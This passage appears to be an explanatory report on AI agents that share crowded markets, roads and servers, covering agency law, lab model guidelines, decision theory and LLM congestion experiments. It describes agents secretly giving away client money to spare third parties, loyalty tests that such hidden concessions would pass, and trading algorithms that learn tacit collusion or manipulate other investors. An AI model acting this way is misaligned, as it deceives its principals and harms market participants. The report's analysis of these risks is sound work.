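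Penalties help keep human agents loyal but don't deter a program, so any liability for a disloyal trading agent would probably fall on its operator or developer. Riedl and Desai (2025) argue in *AI Agents and the Law* that developers should train agents to be loyal anyway. In one of their examples, a customer asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $500. Two sellers offer the same model, and the agent buys from the more expensive one because that seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause the agent's training favors. The customer stays within budget but pays more because of the developer's values. In much the same way, an agent that sells late to spare a pension fund puts its developer's values ahead of its principal's financial interests.

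It is worse if the agent does this secretly. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) explains that the law imposes strict duties on doctors and other trusted experts because their clients are vulnerable to expertise they don't share. The saver in the falling-fund example is vulnerable in the same way. One agent's sale costs outsiders about $200, so an agent that gave their losses a tenth of the weight of the saver's would give up as much as $20 of the saver's money to prevent that loss. The saver would not notice $20 missing from a $20,000 sale in a falling market, but $20 from each of 200,000 clients comes to $4 million.

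Some tests of loyalty would also miss small concessions that an agent hides from its principal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns five duties from agency law into events that a program can check in the record of a negotiation. An agent breaches the duty of loyalty if it accepts terms worse than the principal's limit. The benchmark reports separately how far the deal beats that limit, so an agent could secretly give away $20 on every deal and still get a perfect loyalty score.

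The sacrifice may also achieve nothing. Suppose the long road in the two-road example takes half an hour instead of an hour. The 1,000 drivers now split evenly, because the short road also takes half an hour when 500 of them use it. If one agent moves its client from the short road to the long one, the short road gets slightly faster, so a driver with a less scrupulous agent switches to it, and everyone's trip still takes half an hour.

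An agent may not know whether restraint would help other people. If the bad news about the fund is true, selling quickly brings the price down to what the fund is worth before more savers buy at too high a price. The agent can see that the price is falling, but it usually can't tell whether it has fallen too far.

### The limits of loyalty

Loyalty does not oblige an agent to do everything a client wants. The *Restatement* requires an agent to obey only lawful instructions, and an agent who wrongs somebody is liable even when following orders. Riedl and Desai make the same exception for AI agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a research review, describes a proposal for "Law-Following AIs", which would refuse to break the law even if their principals told them to.

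None of this protects the pension fund much, because selling a falling fund is legal. Riedl and Desai argue that agency law protects against external costs more generally, since a principal can't keep the benefits of an agent's deals and reject the liabilities. But the rules they describe mostly protect people who deal with the agent, such as a seller who wants to be paid. The pension fund trades in the same market as the saver's agent but never deals with that agent.

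A doctor owes loyalty to the patient but may refuse to prescribe an antibiotic for a mild infection that will probably clear up by itself, partly because heavy use breeds resistant bacteria that endanger other people. Doctors don't have to calculate this risk for every patient, because they can follow published guidelines. They can also tell the patient why they refused.

Loyalty can even require restraint when an operator's clients are making one another worse off. If all the agents in the falling-fund example spread their sales over the day, each client gains $100 on average. An agent that serves only one client would still sell before the others, but an operator has a duty to every client and can't sell first for all of them. Investment managers face the same problem when several clients want to sell the same share, and they commonly combine the orders and give everyone the average price.

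Clients can also consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. Under the *Restatement*, their consent is valid provided the agent acts in good faith and discloses the important facts. An operator could ask for it when a client opens an account. Many clients would have good reason to agree, since they don't know in advance whether they would be near the front of the queue.

A small operator has a weaker case for making its clients wait. If it ran a tenth of the agents, holding its clients back until the others had sold would nearly double those clients' losses. It could hardly defend that as loyalty, and clients who understood the arrangement would probably refuse.

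### Does one sale make a difference?

The philosopher Jonathan Glover challenged the excuse "it makes no difference whether or not I do it" in 1975. In his example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. If every bandit takes one bowl, each leaves one villager hungry. If every bandit instead takes one bean from each bowl, the villagers lose just as much, but no bandit has taken more than one bean from anyone. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even if that share is too small for any villager to notice.

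Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that such acts matter individually, at least on average. If a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time customers have bought 25, most purchases have no effect on the next order. But one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is that the butcher orders one more.

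Mark Budolfson objected that real supply chains have slack. If shops throw away unsold chickens and farms ignore small changes in orders, the chance that one purchase matters may be far below one in 25, and the expected effect far below one chicken. Julia Nefsky objected that some harms have no trigger. Perhaps no single bean determines whether a villager feels hungry, in which case there is no large effect to multiply by a small chance. Nefsky later suggested that people can help to bring about a good outcome without being decisive, as long as the outcome might still not happen because too few of them act.

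Kagan's reasoning applies better to crowded markets and roads than to buying chickens. Share prices move in steps of a cent or so. Most small sales don't move the price, but one that does affects everyone behind it in the queue, so each sale in the falling-fund example costs outsiders about $200 on average. Budolfson's objection applies where there is spare capacity, as on a server at half load, but not on a server that is nearly full.

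So a single agent usually does make a difference when crowding is severe. It may make none when somebody else is ready to take its place, as on the road that takes half an hour either way. Nefsky's suggestion doesn't help there, because one patient driver can't contribute to a faster road if impatient drivers are sure to fill it.

### From one agent to every copy

The excuse looks much weaker when a developer makes it. A developer that changes how its model reacts to bad news can change 200,000 sales at once. Together those sales are worth $4 billion, which is enough for everyone to notice.

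It doesn't follow that each copy has the same responsibility, because one copy's waiting doesn't make the others wait, however alike they are. Some decision theorists think a copy should still choose as if it were choosing for all of them. Without that assumption, the argument applies to the people who can change the rule, and to a single agent only for its own small share.

Size doesn't guarantee that restraint will work, either. In the example where both roads take half an hour, an operator that guides 400 of the 1,000 drivers could keep all of them off the short road, but 500 of the other 600 would use it and it would still take half an hour. An operator that guides 800 could reduce total travel time, which is lowest when 250 drivers use the short road and it takes 15 minutes. The 200 independent drivers will all use it, so the operator should send 50 of its clients there and the rest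 the long way. Its clients then average 29 minutes and the independent drivers 15, so the independent drivers get four fifths of the time saved without sacrificing anything.

A developer and an operator also have different duties. The operator owes loyalty to its clients, so it needs their consent before it spends their money to benefit strangers. A developer that only supplies the model has no such relationship with them, so it has more freedom to protect the public. But it knows less about the market, and the savers may not know which company made the model.

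### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how they want their models to balance clients' interests against other people's. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want "but won't violate safety codes that protect others". A contractor doesn't write the safety code or calculate the fire risk to each neighbor, but nobody has yet written a code for most kinds of crowding.

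Where no firm rule applies, Askell and colleagues want Claude to weigh costs and benefits, including how severe and widespread a harm is and how much difference Claude's own action makes. For one agent among many, these considerations conflict, because the harm is widespread but would be almost as large without that agent.

The constitution also describes Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices", because many people send it similar messages. It recommends that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and look for the best response to all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million could do harm with the answer.

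This exercise might not reveal a crowding problem, because it deals with a mixed group of users, a few of whom may have bad intentions. In the falling-fund example, all 1,000 savers have good intentions and each sale would be harmless alone, so a model that evaluates each request separately will sell for all of them. To detect the problem, it would have to evaluate the effect of all of them selling in the same minute. That is a natural extension of the exercise, but a developer should probably spell it out.

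Scale is also a reason for Claude not to act on its own judgment. Askell and colleagues warn that its errors can compound or be duplicated across conversations, which may make them harder to correct. Restraint can be one of these errors. If every copy wrongly decided to delay selling for the market's sake, 200,000 savers could be stuck in a failing fund. The constitution therefore asks for a strong presumption in favor of conventional behavior. If Claude has doubts, it should raise concerns or decline the task, preferably before starting, instead of taking drastic action on its own.

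Claude also should not secretly hold back effort on a principal's task. If it does only part of the task, it should say so rather than present weaker work as its best. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. By analogy, a trading agent could tell the saver about the likely effect on other sellers, but should not secretly start working for those sellers.

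OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, last revised on 29 October 2026. In the new version, OpenAI asks models to account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, attend to the people affected and follow relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). These instructions could cover crowding if the model can foresee it. If brokers adopted a norm of patient selling, a model following the Spec would have a reason to respect it.

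OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should use good judgment where their instructions don't cover something, while remaining faithful to what people intend. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* also says agents should fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects. The saver's instruction to "move the money somewhere safer" doesn't specify how fast to do it. An agent that sells over an hour may therefore be using its discretion, but it would be disobeying if it had been told to sell immediately.

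Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that users can now explicitly override the Spec's principle on controlling side effects, which has moved from root level, the highest, to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. Under the Spec, a model should also point out consequences the user may have overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would decide on reflection as the user's actual decision. An agent could therefore tell the saver that waiting might be better for everyone, but it couldn't assume the saver would agree.

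Anthropic and OpenAI both prefer a model that speaks up to one that quietly acts for the public. They seem to differ more on how far a client can stop a model from considering third parties. Anthropic wants Claude to do what is most beneficial overall when a client's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties. In its previous Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to obey users and developers unless an instruction fell into specific categories that call for refusal or a safer response. Mowshowitz describes this chain of command as fundamentally unchanged. An ordinary order to sell a fund is unlikely to fall into any of those categories.

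### When restraint becomes collusion

If all the agents did hold back, the buyers might have a complaint, because the $100 each client gains from slower selling comes from people who would otherwise have bought at a lower price. Sellers who agree to hold back supply to get a better price are a cartel, even if they also prevent a panic.

Trading algorithms can learn to trade less aggressively without any agreement to do so. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market based on Kyle's model, in which several informed traders learned by trial and error. Although the traders could not communicate, they often learned to trade less aggressively on their information than competitors normally would, which raised their profits.

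Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two causes. When there was little random trading and prices were not very efficient, the algorithms learned to trade cautiously and to punish apparent cheating by trading aggressively for a while. In other markets, the algorithms learned badly. They stopped trying aggressive trades after a few unlucky losses, much like the investors in the redemption game that avoided a good fund after losing money in it.

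Kyle's model shows how much this restraint can cost other people. If ten traders with the same inside information compete, the price moves on average 91% of the way to the asset's true value. If together they trade only as much as one insider would, it moves 50% of the way. Their combined profit is about 74% higher, and the money comes from uninformed traders. So the kind of restraint that can prevent harm when savers are all fleeing the same fund can cause harm among informed speculators.

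AI speculators could also exploit savers' agents. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes newer research by Dou and Goldstein, in which informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. An agent that sells when its client's losses pass 15% behaves rather like one of these investors.

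Competition law depends heavily on whether firms coordinated. A firm is normally free to decide on its own to trade slowly, even if it expects its rivals to do the same. American courts call this conscious parallelism and do not treat it alone as proof of an agreement. European Union law also prohibits "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. Algorithms that learn restraint separately may therefore be legal even if their effect resembles a cartel's. The bond dealers' unspoken agreement not to flood the market, however, could attract a regulator's attention.

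A shared supplier complicates matters. In the *Eturas* case (2016), Lithuanian travel agencies used the same online booking system. Its administrator sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts and built the cap into the software. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a court could presume that agencies which knew about the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they distanced themselves from it or otherwise rebutted the presumption. A similar problem could arise if a developer told competing brokers that its model would make all their clients sell slowly.

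An operator is less likely to break competition law if it slows only its own clients' orders, as is an exchange that applies a public limit to everybody under a regulator's supervision. Restraint that gets the fleet's clients a better price is easy to justify to those clients, but a competition authority may see it as price-fixing. The authority is less likely to object if the restraint costs the clients money to protect other people, but the operator will find that harder to justify to the clients.

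### Four positions on the agent's duty

On one view, an agent has no duty to account for its combined effect with other agents. It gets the best legal result for its client and leaves the venue to manage crowding. This works best when the venue can measure and limit the load. It works badly on a free website, where an agent isn't charged for the delay it causes, or in a market that collapses before the exchange can react.

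Under **a duty only to disclose**, the agent warns its client when many other agents are likely to act at the same time, and the operator explains how its agents behave when that happens. This takes little effort and respects the client's right to choose. It can also backfire, because sellers who know about one another may race to sell first, as in Carlin and colleagues' model. The operator could avoid that danger by telling the trading venue or the regulator how many agents it runs, as long as they kept the figure confidential.

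Under a duty to follow set limits, the agent obeys a cap or delay that someone else has chosen, as a contractor obeys a safety code. It doesn't have to estimate what other agents will do or decide how much a stranger's loss matters, and its client can read the rule beforehand. But whoever sets the limit needs to know the total load and apply the limit to enough of the competing agents. A fixed limit may also hurt a client who needs money urgently, unless it allows exceptions.

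Under a duty to weigh external costs, an agent counts other people's losses in each decision. In principle this is the most precise approach, because the agent can take into account whether its client needs cash tomorrow or could wait a month. But it normally can't observe the fleet's combined effect, and somebody has to decide how much weight other people's losses get. If that person chooses badly, every copy of the agent repeats the mistake with its client's money. Until agents have better information, it makes more sense for regulators, venues and developers to weigh these losses when they set limits, and for operators to do so with their clients' consent.

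A modest version of this last duty avoids most of these problems. When two options are equally good for the client, the agent picks the one that burdens others less. An agent that needs a large file by morning can download it at a random time during the night instead of exactly at midnight, and its client loses nothing.

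## Decision rules that take other copies into account

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each need to download the same file for a different client, and two equal servers both have it. All the copies simultaneously read a notice that correctly says server A is less busy, but the few people now using the servers will be gone by the time the agents' requests arrive. Each agent then waits a tenth of a second for every agent on its server, including itself. Each therefore waits 100 seconds if all 1,000 use one server, but 50 seconds if they divide evenly between the two.

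### Four ways to choose a server

Under the simplest rule, each agent ignores the others. All 1,000 pick A because it is less busy, and everyone waits 100 seconds while B sits idle. Engineers who spread work across computers call this a herd effect, and it often appears when information about load is out of date.

A cleverer agent predicts what the others will do and picks the best response for its own client. If it expects them to follow the notice, it picks B, where it would wait a tenth of a second if it were alone. But its copies make the same prediction, so all 1,000 go to B and wait 100 seconds. If the agents foresee this as well, they all go back to A. Further reasoning only changes which server they overload. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a similar problem for teams of identical language-model agents, in which an agent that tries to predict a copy of itself only reproduces its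 own uncertainty.

Game theorists would look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing alone. Any exact 500–500 split is one, because an agent that switched would make its new server the busier of the two. But there are a vast number of such splits, and a copy has no way to know which half it belongs to. In another equilibrium, all the copies use the same *mixed strategy*, a rule that picks among actions at random with set probabilities. Each copy picks A with probability ½. An agent that expects the others to do this will wait 50.05 seconds on average at either server, so it neither gains nor loses by choosing at random. It could just as well follow the notice, and if every copy does that, they all end up at A again.

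Under another possible rule, the agent picks the server with the lowest sum of its client's wait and the external cost, which here is the total delay it causes for others. To calculate this, the agent must know how many others will be on each server when its request arrives and how fast the delay grows with load. If the agents arrived one at a time and could see the current loads, they would split evenly, but so would selfish agents. If the agent has only a forecast that the others will go to A, the external cost is one more reason to pick B, and its copies will pick B too.

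Having agents count the harm they cause others helps when selfish agents would divide themselves among the options in the wrong numbers. On Pigou's two roads, 1,000 selfish drivers all take the short road, although it would be better if only 500 did. Drivers who count the delay they cause others will agree that 500 should take it, but if they are identical, they still need a way to decide which 500.

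*Policy-level choice* means choosing the rule that one would want every copy in the same situation to follow, instead of the best single act. Let every copy pick A with probability p. Any two copies then land on the same server with probability p² + (1 − p)², so the expected wait in seconds is

0.1 × [1 + 999 × (p² + (1 − p)²)]

This is 100 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its lowest value, 50.05, when p is ½. At p = ½, the number of agents on A averages 500, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or about 16, and is between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time.

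Leaving the split to chance therefore adds a twentieth of a second to each client's wait compared with an exact split. In general, it lengthens the average wait by a fraction 1/N, where N is the number of copies. That is 0.1% for 1,000 copies, but 10% for ten and 50% for two.

### Why identical agents may need chance

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. If its copies choose a server using only the same notice, they all pick the same one, however clever the program is. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, trace the general result to Dana Angluin, who proved in 1980 that identical, anonymous processors can't take on different roles using a deterministic algorithm.

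The difficulty appears in a well-known puzzle in which philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all run the same program in step, each may pick up the fork on the left and then wait forever for the one on the right. Lehmann and Rabin, in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that, under certain natural assumptions, no deterministic program shared by all the philosophers can prevent this. The philosophers can avoid it by tossing coins to decide which fork to reach for first.

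Any other difference between the agents would also work. Agents with even account numbers could use A and those with odd numbers B, or the operator could assign each agent a server. Agents that can exchange messages could each draw a random number and announce it, and the 500 with the highest numbers could take A. Patil and colleagues built this idea into a neural network and tested it on a game in which two agents score only if they choose differently. Agents that toss separate coins succeed half the time, but agents that could see one another's random numbers succeeded every time. The network failed to adapt when the researchers trained it with two agents and tested it with three. The messages are well worth sending for a pair of agents, but for 1,000 copies choosing a server they would save each client only a twentieth of a second.

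The coin tosses also have to be independent. If an operator starts every agent from the same random seed, all 1,000 coins come up the same way.

Sometimes the copies need to match instead. If many copies must store their results on the same server, and either of two servers would do, copies that each tossed a coin would rarely all pick the same one. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) shows that the loss from this kind of failure to coordinate can grow exponentially with the number of players. Identical programs can avoid it with any fixed tie-break, such as choosing the server whose name comes first alphabetically. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that many language models playing against copies of themselves were better at making the same choice than at making different ones.

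### Whether a copy would want to break the rule

In the two-road example, the best common rule is for each driver to take the short road with probability ½. But a driver randomly assigned the long road could save half an hour by taking the short one instead. Similarly, the savers' agents in the falling-fund example could spread out their selling by each picking a random time during the day, but each would get a better price by selling first.

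Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, show that this temptation disappears if all the agents want the same thing. Suppose the members of a team all receive the same payoff and follow the same rule. If no small change to that rule would improve the team's result, no single member can improve it by acting differently.

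To prove this, suppose one member could help the team by switching to some other action. Let every member switch to that action with a tiny probability. If the probability is small enough, two members will almost never switch at once, and when exactly one does, the team gains on average. So a small change to the shared rule would have improved the result, which contradicts the assumption that no small change could.

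Drivers who all want to minimize the total travel time are a team of this kind. Once each takes the short road with probability ½, none can reduce the total by choosing differently. Counting the external cost therefore removes each driver's reason to deviate from the policy, while choosing at the policy level determines how the drivers divide between the roads.

Several members acting together may still be able to do better. Emmons and colleagues describe two identical taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and the other to work. If each taxi tosses a coin, they serve 1.5 groups on average. If one taxi starts to favor the trip home, the other should always go to work, and together they can serve both groups. An operator could use this by making half of its agents favor server A and half favor server B. But if an update made all of them favor A, the load would become unbalanced.

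### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a form of policy-level choice in 1983 and called it *superrationality*. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) describes a game in which 20 friends each had to cooperate or defect without conferring. Each would earn $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected, but whatever the others did, a player would earn more by defecting. Fourteen friends defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each.

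Hofstadter thought they should all have cooperated. If reasoning leads to an answer, it should lead every rational player to the same one, just as everyone who divides 507 by 13 correctly gets 39. The players would then either all cooperate and get $57 each, or all defect and get only $19 each.

One friend objected that a single player's choice wouldn't affect what anybody else did. Causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes, supports the friend. Functional decision theory supports Hofstadter when the players all use the same reasoning, because they will then reach the same conclusion. Hofstadter's friends evidently did not reason alike, since they split 14 to 6. Copies of a model come closer to reasoning alike, although differences in their instructions and random choices can still lead them to different answers.

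A developer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because changing its model changes how every copy behaves. The dispute matters only for a single agent deciding on its own whether to hold back.

Hofstadter also saw that the best rule for everyone to follow may be random. In the "Platonia Dilemma", 20 people can each send a telegram to claim a billion dollars, but nobody gets anything unless exactly one person sends one. The best rule is for each to roll a 20-sided die and send a telegram only if a chosen number comes up. Exactly one person then sends a telegram about 38% of the time. Someone whose number doesn't come up may be tempted to send one anyway, but in Hofstadter's view anyone who would do that never really decided to obey the die. An operator can remove the temptation by having a separate program roll the die and carry out the result.

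### Kantian equilibrium in a shared fishery

The economist John Roemer has applied similar reasoning to shared resources. *How we cooperate … perhaps* (Roemer, 2015) defines a *simple Kantian equilibrium* as the action that each player would most like everybody to take. For players who use different amounts of a resource, it also defines a *multiplicative Kantian equilibrium*, in which nobody would want everyone's amount scaled up or down by the same factor.

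Suppose a lake yields 10 − E/100 fish per hour of fishing when all the fishers together spend E hours on it. Each fisher keeps what they catch and values an hour of free time at two fish. If there are very many selfish fishers, they will keep adding hours until an hour yields only two fish, which happens at a total of 800 hours. Fishing is then no better than staying at home. If instead each fisher adds time only when they would like everybody to add time in the same proportion, they will stop at a total of 400 hours. An hour then yields six fish, four more than the free time is worth, so together they gain the equivalent of 1,600 fish.

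The calculation also works for other lakes. Let G(E) be the total catch. A fisher who works Eᵢ of the E hours catches (Eᵢ/E)·G(E). If everyone multiplies their hours by r, this becomes (Eᵢ/E)·G(rE), and its derivative at r = 1 is

Eᵢ · G′(E)

The fisher therefore values each hour of their own fishing at G′(E), the amount that one more hour adds to the total catch. A selfish fisher counts something close to the average catch per hour, G(E)/E, which is higher because it includes fish that others would have caught. The Kantian fisher thus accounts for the whole external cost without estimating anyone else's loss, or even caring about it. Roemer proves that the outcome is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no change could make one fisher better off without making another worse off. This holds even if the fishers have different preferences, as long as all of them fish and each extra hour adds less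 to the total catch than the one before.

The question each person asks has to fit the way people share the resource. Roemer shows that if hunters divide their catch equally, each should ask whether everyone should hunt the same number of extra hours, rather than the same percentage more. Agents that draw on a shared service would also need to know how it divides its capacity.

Software can learn to act this way. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) tested learning programs on a simulated lake that holds up to 20 tons of fish per agent and whose remaining stock doubles every month. The Kantian learners settled on 10 tons each per month and kept the lake stocked for the full 12 months, even with 200 agents. Ordinary learners tried to take more than 40 tons each and emptied it in the first month. The Kantian learners needed a shared random seed during training so that they would all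 try the same action at once. Without it, 200 of them also emptied the lake in the first month.

### When "what if every copy did this?" gives the wrong answer

With two servers, asking what would happen if every copy made the same choice rules out both options, because every client waits 100 seconds whether all the copies pick A or all pick B. *Kant-Q* has the same limitation, since it compares only outcomes in which all the agents take the same action. The remedy is to ask what would happen if every copy followed the same rule, and to consider rules that choose at random. Anthropic's exercise of imagining 1,000 users who send the same message would need the same change. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the move from actions to policies the main open direction for their method.

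Finding the best random rule can be hard. Istrate proves that the problem is NP-hard even for games with two players, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every large case. The best rule is easy to find for two equal servers, but a fleet that books seats on thousands of flights might have to settle for a rule that is good but not the best. The best common rule also isn't always random. Emmons and colleagues imagine ten robots that earn 1 if they all choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b while the rest choose c. If each robot randomly chose between b and c, they would get the higher reward at most 39% of the time, so they should all choose a.

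Clients may also have different needs. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 need the file now and the rest need it by morning. If the agents reject downloading now because it would be bad for everyone to do it, the urgent clients wait needlessly. A better rule is to download now if the file is urgent and otherwise at a random time during the night. The urgent clients then wait about five seconds instead of 50. Emmons and colleagues point out that even agents in different situations can agree on a plan like this if they choose it before learning which situation they will be in, behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a *veil of ignorance*. But a patient client can get the file sooner by claiming that it is urgent, and if everyone does so, the wait goes back to 50 seconds. Better reasoning by the agents can't fix that, so somebody has to check the claims or charge for speed.

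An agent often doesn't know how many copies of it there are. This doesn't matter when the copies are choosing between two equal servers, because choosing each with probability ½ is best for any number of copies. It matters a great deal in the Platonia Dilemma, where the players succeed only if exactly one of them sends a telegram. If each player sends one with probability 1/20, which is best for 20 players, but there are 200, they succeed only 0.04% of the time. If 20 and 200 players are equally likely, the best compromise is a probability of about 1 in 155, which succeeds 23.5% of the time, compared with about 37% when the players know the number. An operator or developer could recover much of this loss by giving its agents even a rough count.

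Hofstadter offered readers of *Scientific American* a similar game, with a prize of $1 million divided by the total number of entries. Readers could claim as many entries as they liked on a single postcard. Hofstadter guessed that about 10,000 people would think the problem through. If so, each should have entered once with a probability of 1 in 6,667. More than 2,000 people replied, and some claimed so many entries that the prize was effectively zero.

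A good rule can also fail because other people don't follow it, as in the lottery. Suppose another developer's 500 agents all follow the notice to server A. The original 1,000 copies should then favor server B, but how much they should favor it depends on whose waiting time counts.

| Share of the 1,000 copies sent to A | Average wait for their clients | Wait for the other 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 75 seconds | 100 seconds |
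| 3/8 | 72 seconds | 87.5 seconds |
| 1/4 | 75 seconds | 75 seconds |

Sending three eighths of the copies to A is best for their own clients, because it keeps B relatively uncrowded for the majority who use it. Sending a quarter of them to A is best for everyone overall. A rule that every copy would choose for the whole fleet can therefore still harm people outside it.

The table holds the other agents' behavior fixed, but selfish fishers on the lake would respond to other people's restraint by fishing more. If half of the fishers keep to 200 hours between them, the rest will increase their hours to 600, at which point an hour yields two fish again. The total is then back at 800 hours, and the fishers who held back gain nothing. They can't fix this by choosing a better rule for themselves, because the solution requires a limit that also binds the others.

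Some rules are much more fragile than others. In a game that Hofstadter credits to the mathematician Bob Wolf, 20 people each get $1,000 if nobody pushes a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100 for certain, and everyone else then gets nothing. Holding back has the higher expected payoff only if each of the others has less than about an 11% chance of pushing. With 1,000 players, the limit is about 0.2%. A player with a slight doubt may realize that the others probably share it, and so become more doubtful. The coin-toss rule for the servers is much less fragile. If a tenth of the copies ignore it and follow the notice to A, the average wait rises only from 50.05 to about 50.5 seconds.

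Roemer thinks most people who cooperate do so only once they see enough others cooperating. A fleet could follow a similar rule, holding back only while other fleets do. But if every fleet waits for the others to start, none will, so at least one has to begin without knowing whether the others will follow. A conditional rule also needs evidence about what the others are doing, and *Kant-Q*'s learners have no way to detect or punish an agent that breaks the rule. An agent that sees a short queue can't tell whether other fleets are holding back or just have nothing to download.

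## Experiments in which language-model agents share a scarce resource

In theory, identical agents that all try to avoid a crowd can form one. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) produced this effect with language models in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. In their experiment, 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, chose between two identical roads every morning for 60 simulated days.

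### A warning that caused a jam

When n of the N drivers pick a road, each of them takes this many minutes:

20 + 80n/N

The trip takes 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly and 100 if they all pick the same road. Each agent saw which roads it had taken over the past five days, how long each trip took, and a traffic broadcast that was the same for everybody. The researchers tried four broadcasts, with ten runs of each.

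| Broadcast | Average trip | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost all changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 minutes | About two thirds changed roads each day |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes | They split fairly evenly |
| The same tip plus a warning | 95 minutes | About 96% used the same road, day after day |

The one-sentence warning said that many drivers would probably see the same information and switch to the recommended road, which might then become congested. The agents avoided that road, so it stayed nearly empty, and the next day's tip recommended it again. With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, a driver who alone left the crowded road would cut the trip from 95 minutes to 26, yet only about 7% of agents changed roads on a typical day. The researchers let all ten groups continue to day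 100, and none of them broke out of this pattern.

An agent that cared only about its own client should have taken the empty road, so the clients' interests did not conflict with the public's here. In one run, the agents mentioned other drivers switching or crowding in 89% of their stated reasons. Such explanations may not reflect how a model chooses, but they fit the two-server example, in which each agent avoids a crowd that its copies are avoiding too.

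The agents didn't correct the mistake with experience, and evidence helped only a little. When the broadcast also gave yesterday's travel times, the average trip under the warning fell from 95 minutes to 86. In other runs, the researchers replaced the tip and warning with travel times on day 31. Almost every agent then chose the emptier road, which moved the jam there, and it took several days for the average trip to fall to about 70 minutes.

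Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20, where the unwarned agents saw yesterday's travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all 20 warned. About 70% of unwarned agents chose the emptier road, compared with about 4% of warned ones, so a group with 30% warned should split roughly evenly between the roads. An operator could use this, but would first have to measure both percentages, which could change with the next model.

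The effect depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash already tended to avoid the recommended road. The warning made them avoid it more, but it added only 3 to 5 minutes to the average trip, and neither model got stuck on one road. Under the warning, GPT-5.4 mini's trips took 70 to 75 minutes when it could reason before answering, instead of about 92. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck on one road at its default reasoning setting even with the tip alone, and its trips took 92 minutes. Every prompt also told the agents to consider how other drivers might react, which may have encouraged this second-guessing. Ezaki and colleagues didn't test groups that mix different models.

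### People took the road the agents avoided

The researchers also recruited 240 people to play in 12 groups of 20, with a small bonus for short trips. Groups that saw travel times and groups that saw the tip and warning both averaged about 62 minutes per trip, which is what 20 drivers tossing coins would average. Unlike coin tossers, though, some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it throughout the game. Of 100 GPT agents that received the warning, 98 followed the tip less than 10% of the time. The variety among people may have kept their groups balanced, but the experiment can't prove it.

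Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT-5.4 mini agents, and everybody received the tip and warning. There were eight groups for each mixture of people and agents.

| Agents and people | Average trip for agents | Average trip for people | Average for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 15 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 and 10 | 67 minutes | 57 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 15 and 5 | 80 minutes | 44 minutes | 71 minutes |

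If 15 agents all use one road, their trip takes 80 minutes, while five people on the other road take 40. The results with 15 agents were close to that, because the people learned to use the road the agents avoided. They didn't need to understand why it was empty. They knew that some players were AI, but their average guess at the share was 63% in groups where 25% of players were agents and 69% in groups where 75% were.

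If these agents had been driving for clients, the clients would have suffered from the crowding while people without agents benefited. The opposite happens on an overloaded website, where people without agents may give up and leave. An operator that looked only at the group average would miss the gap between agents and people, since 71 minutes is much better than the 96 minutes that GPT agents averaged in groups without people. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, partly because the researchers tended to fill the groups that had more people before the others, so members of different groups joined at different times.

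### Good news that fills one server

Agents can also crowd a resource when their information is correct and nobody mentions the other users. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one job and a choice of two servers. Server A broke down and then recovered, but a status report two rounds out of date still listed it as unavailable.

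One difficulty was getting the agents to try server A. In a test where they had so far used only server B, none of 1,152 decisions went to A when the instructions did not explain that it could recover. When the agents received a 69-word explanation and a more detailed status report, 58% of GPT-6 Luna agents and 99% of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents tried A. Almost none did when the explanation came with a compact report.

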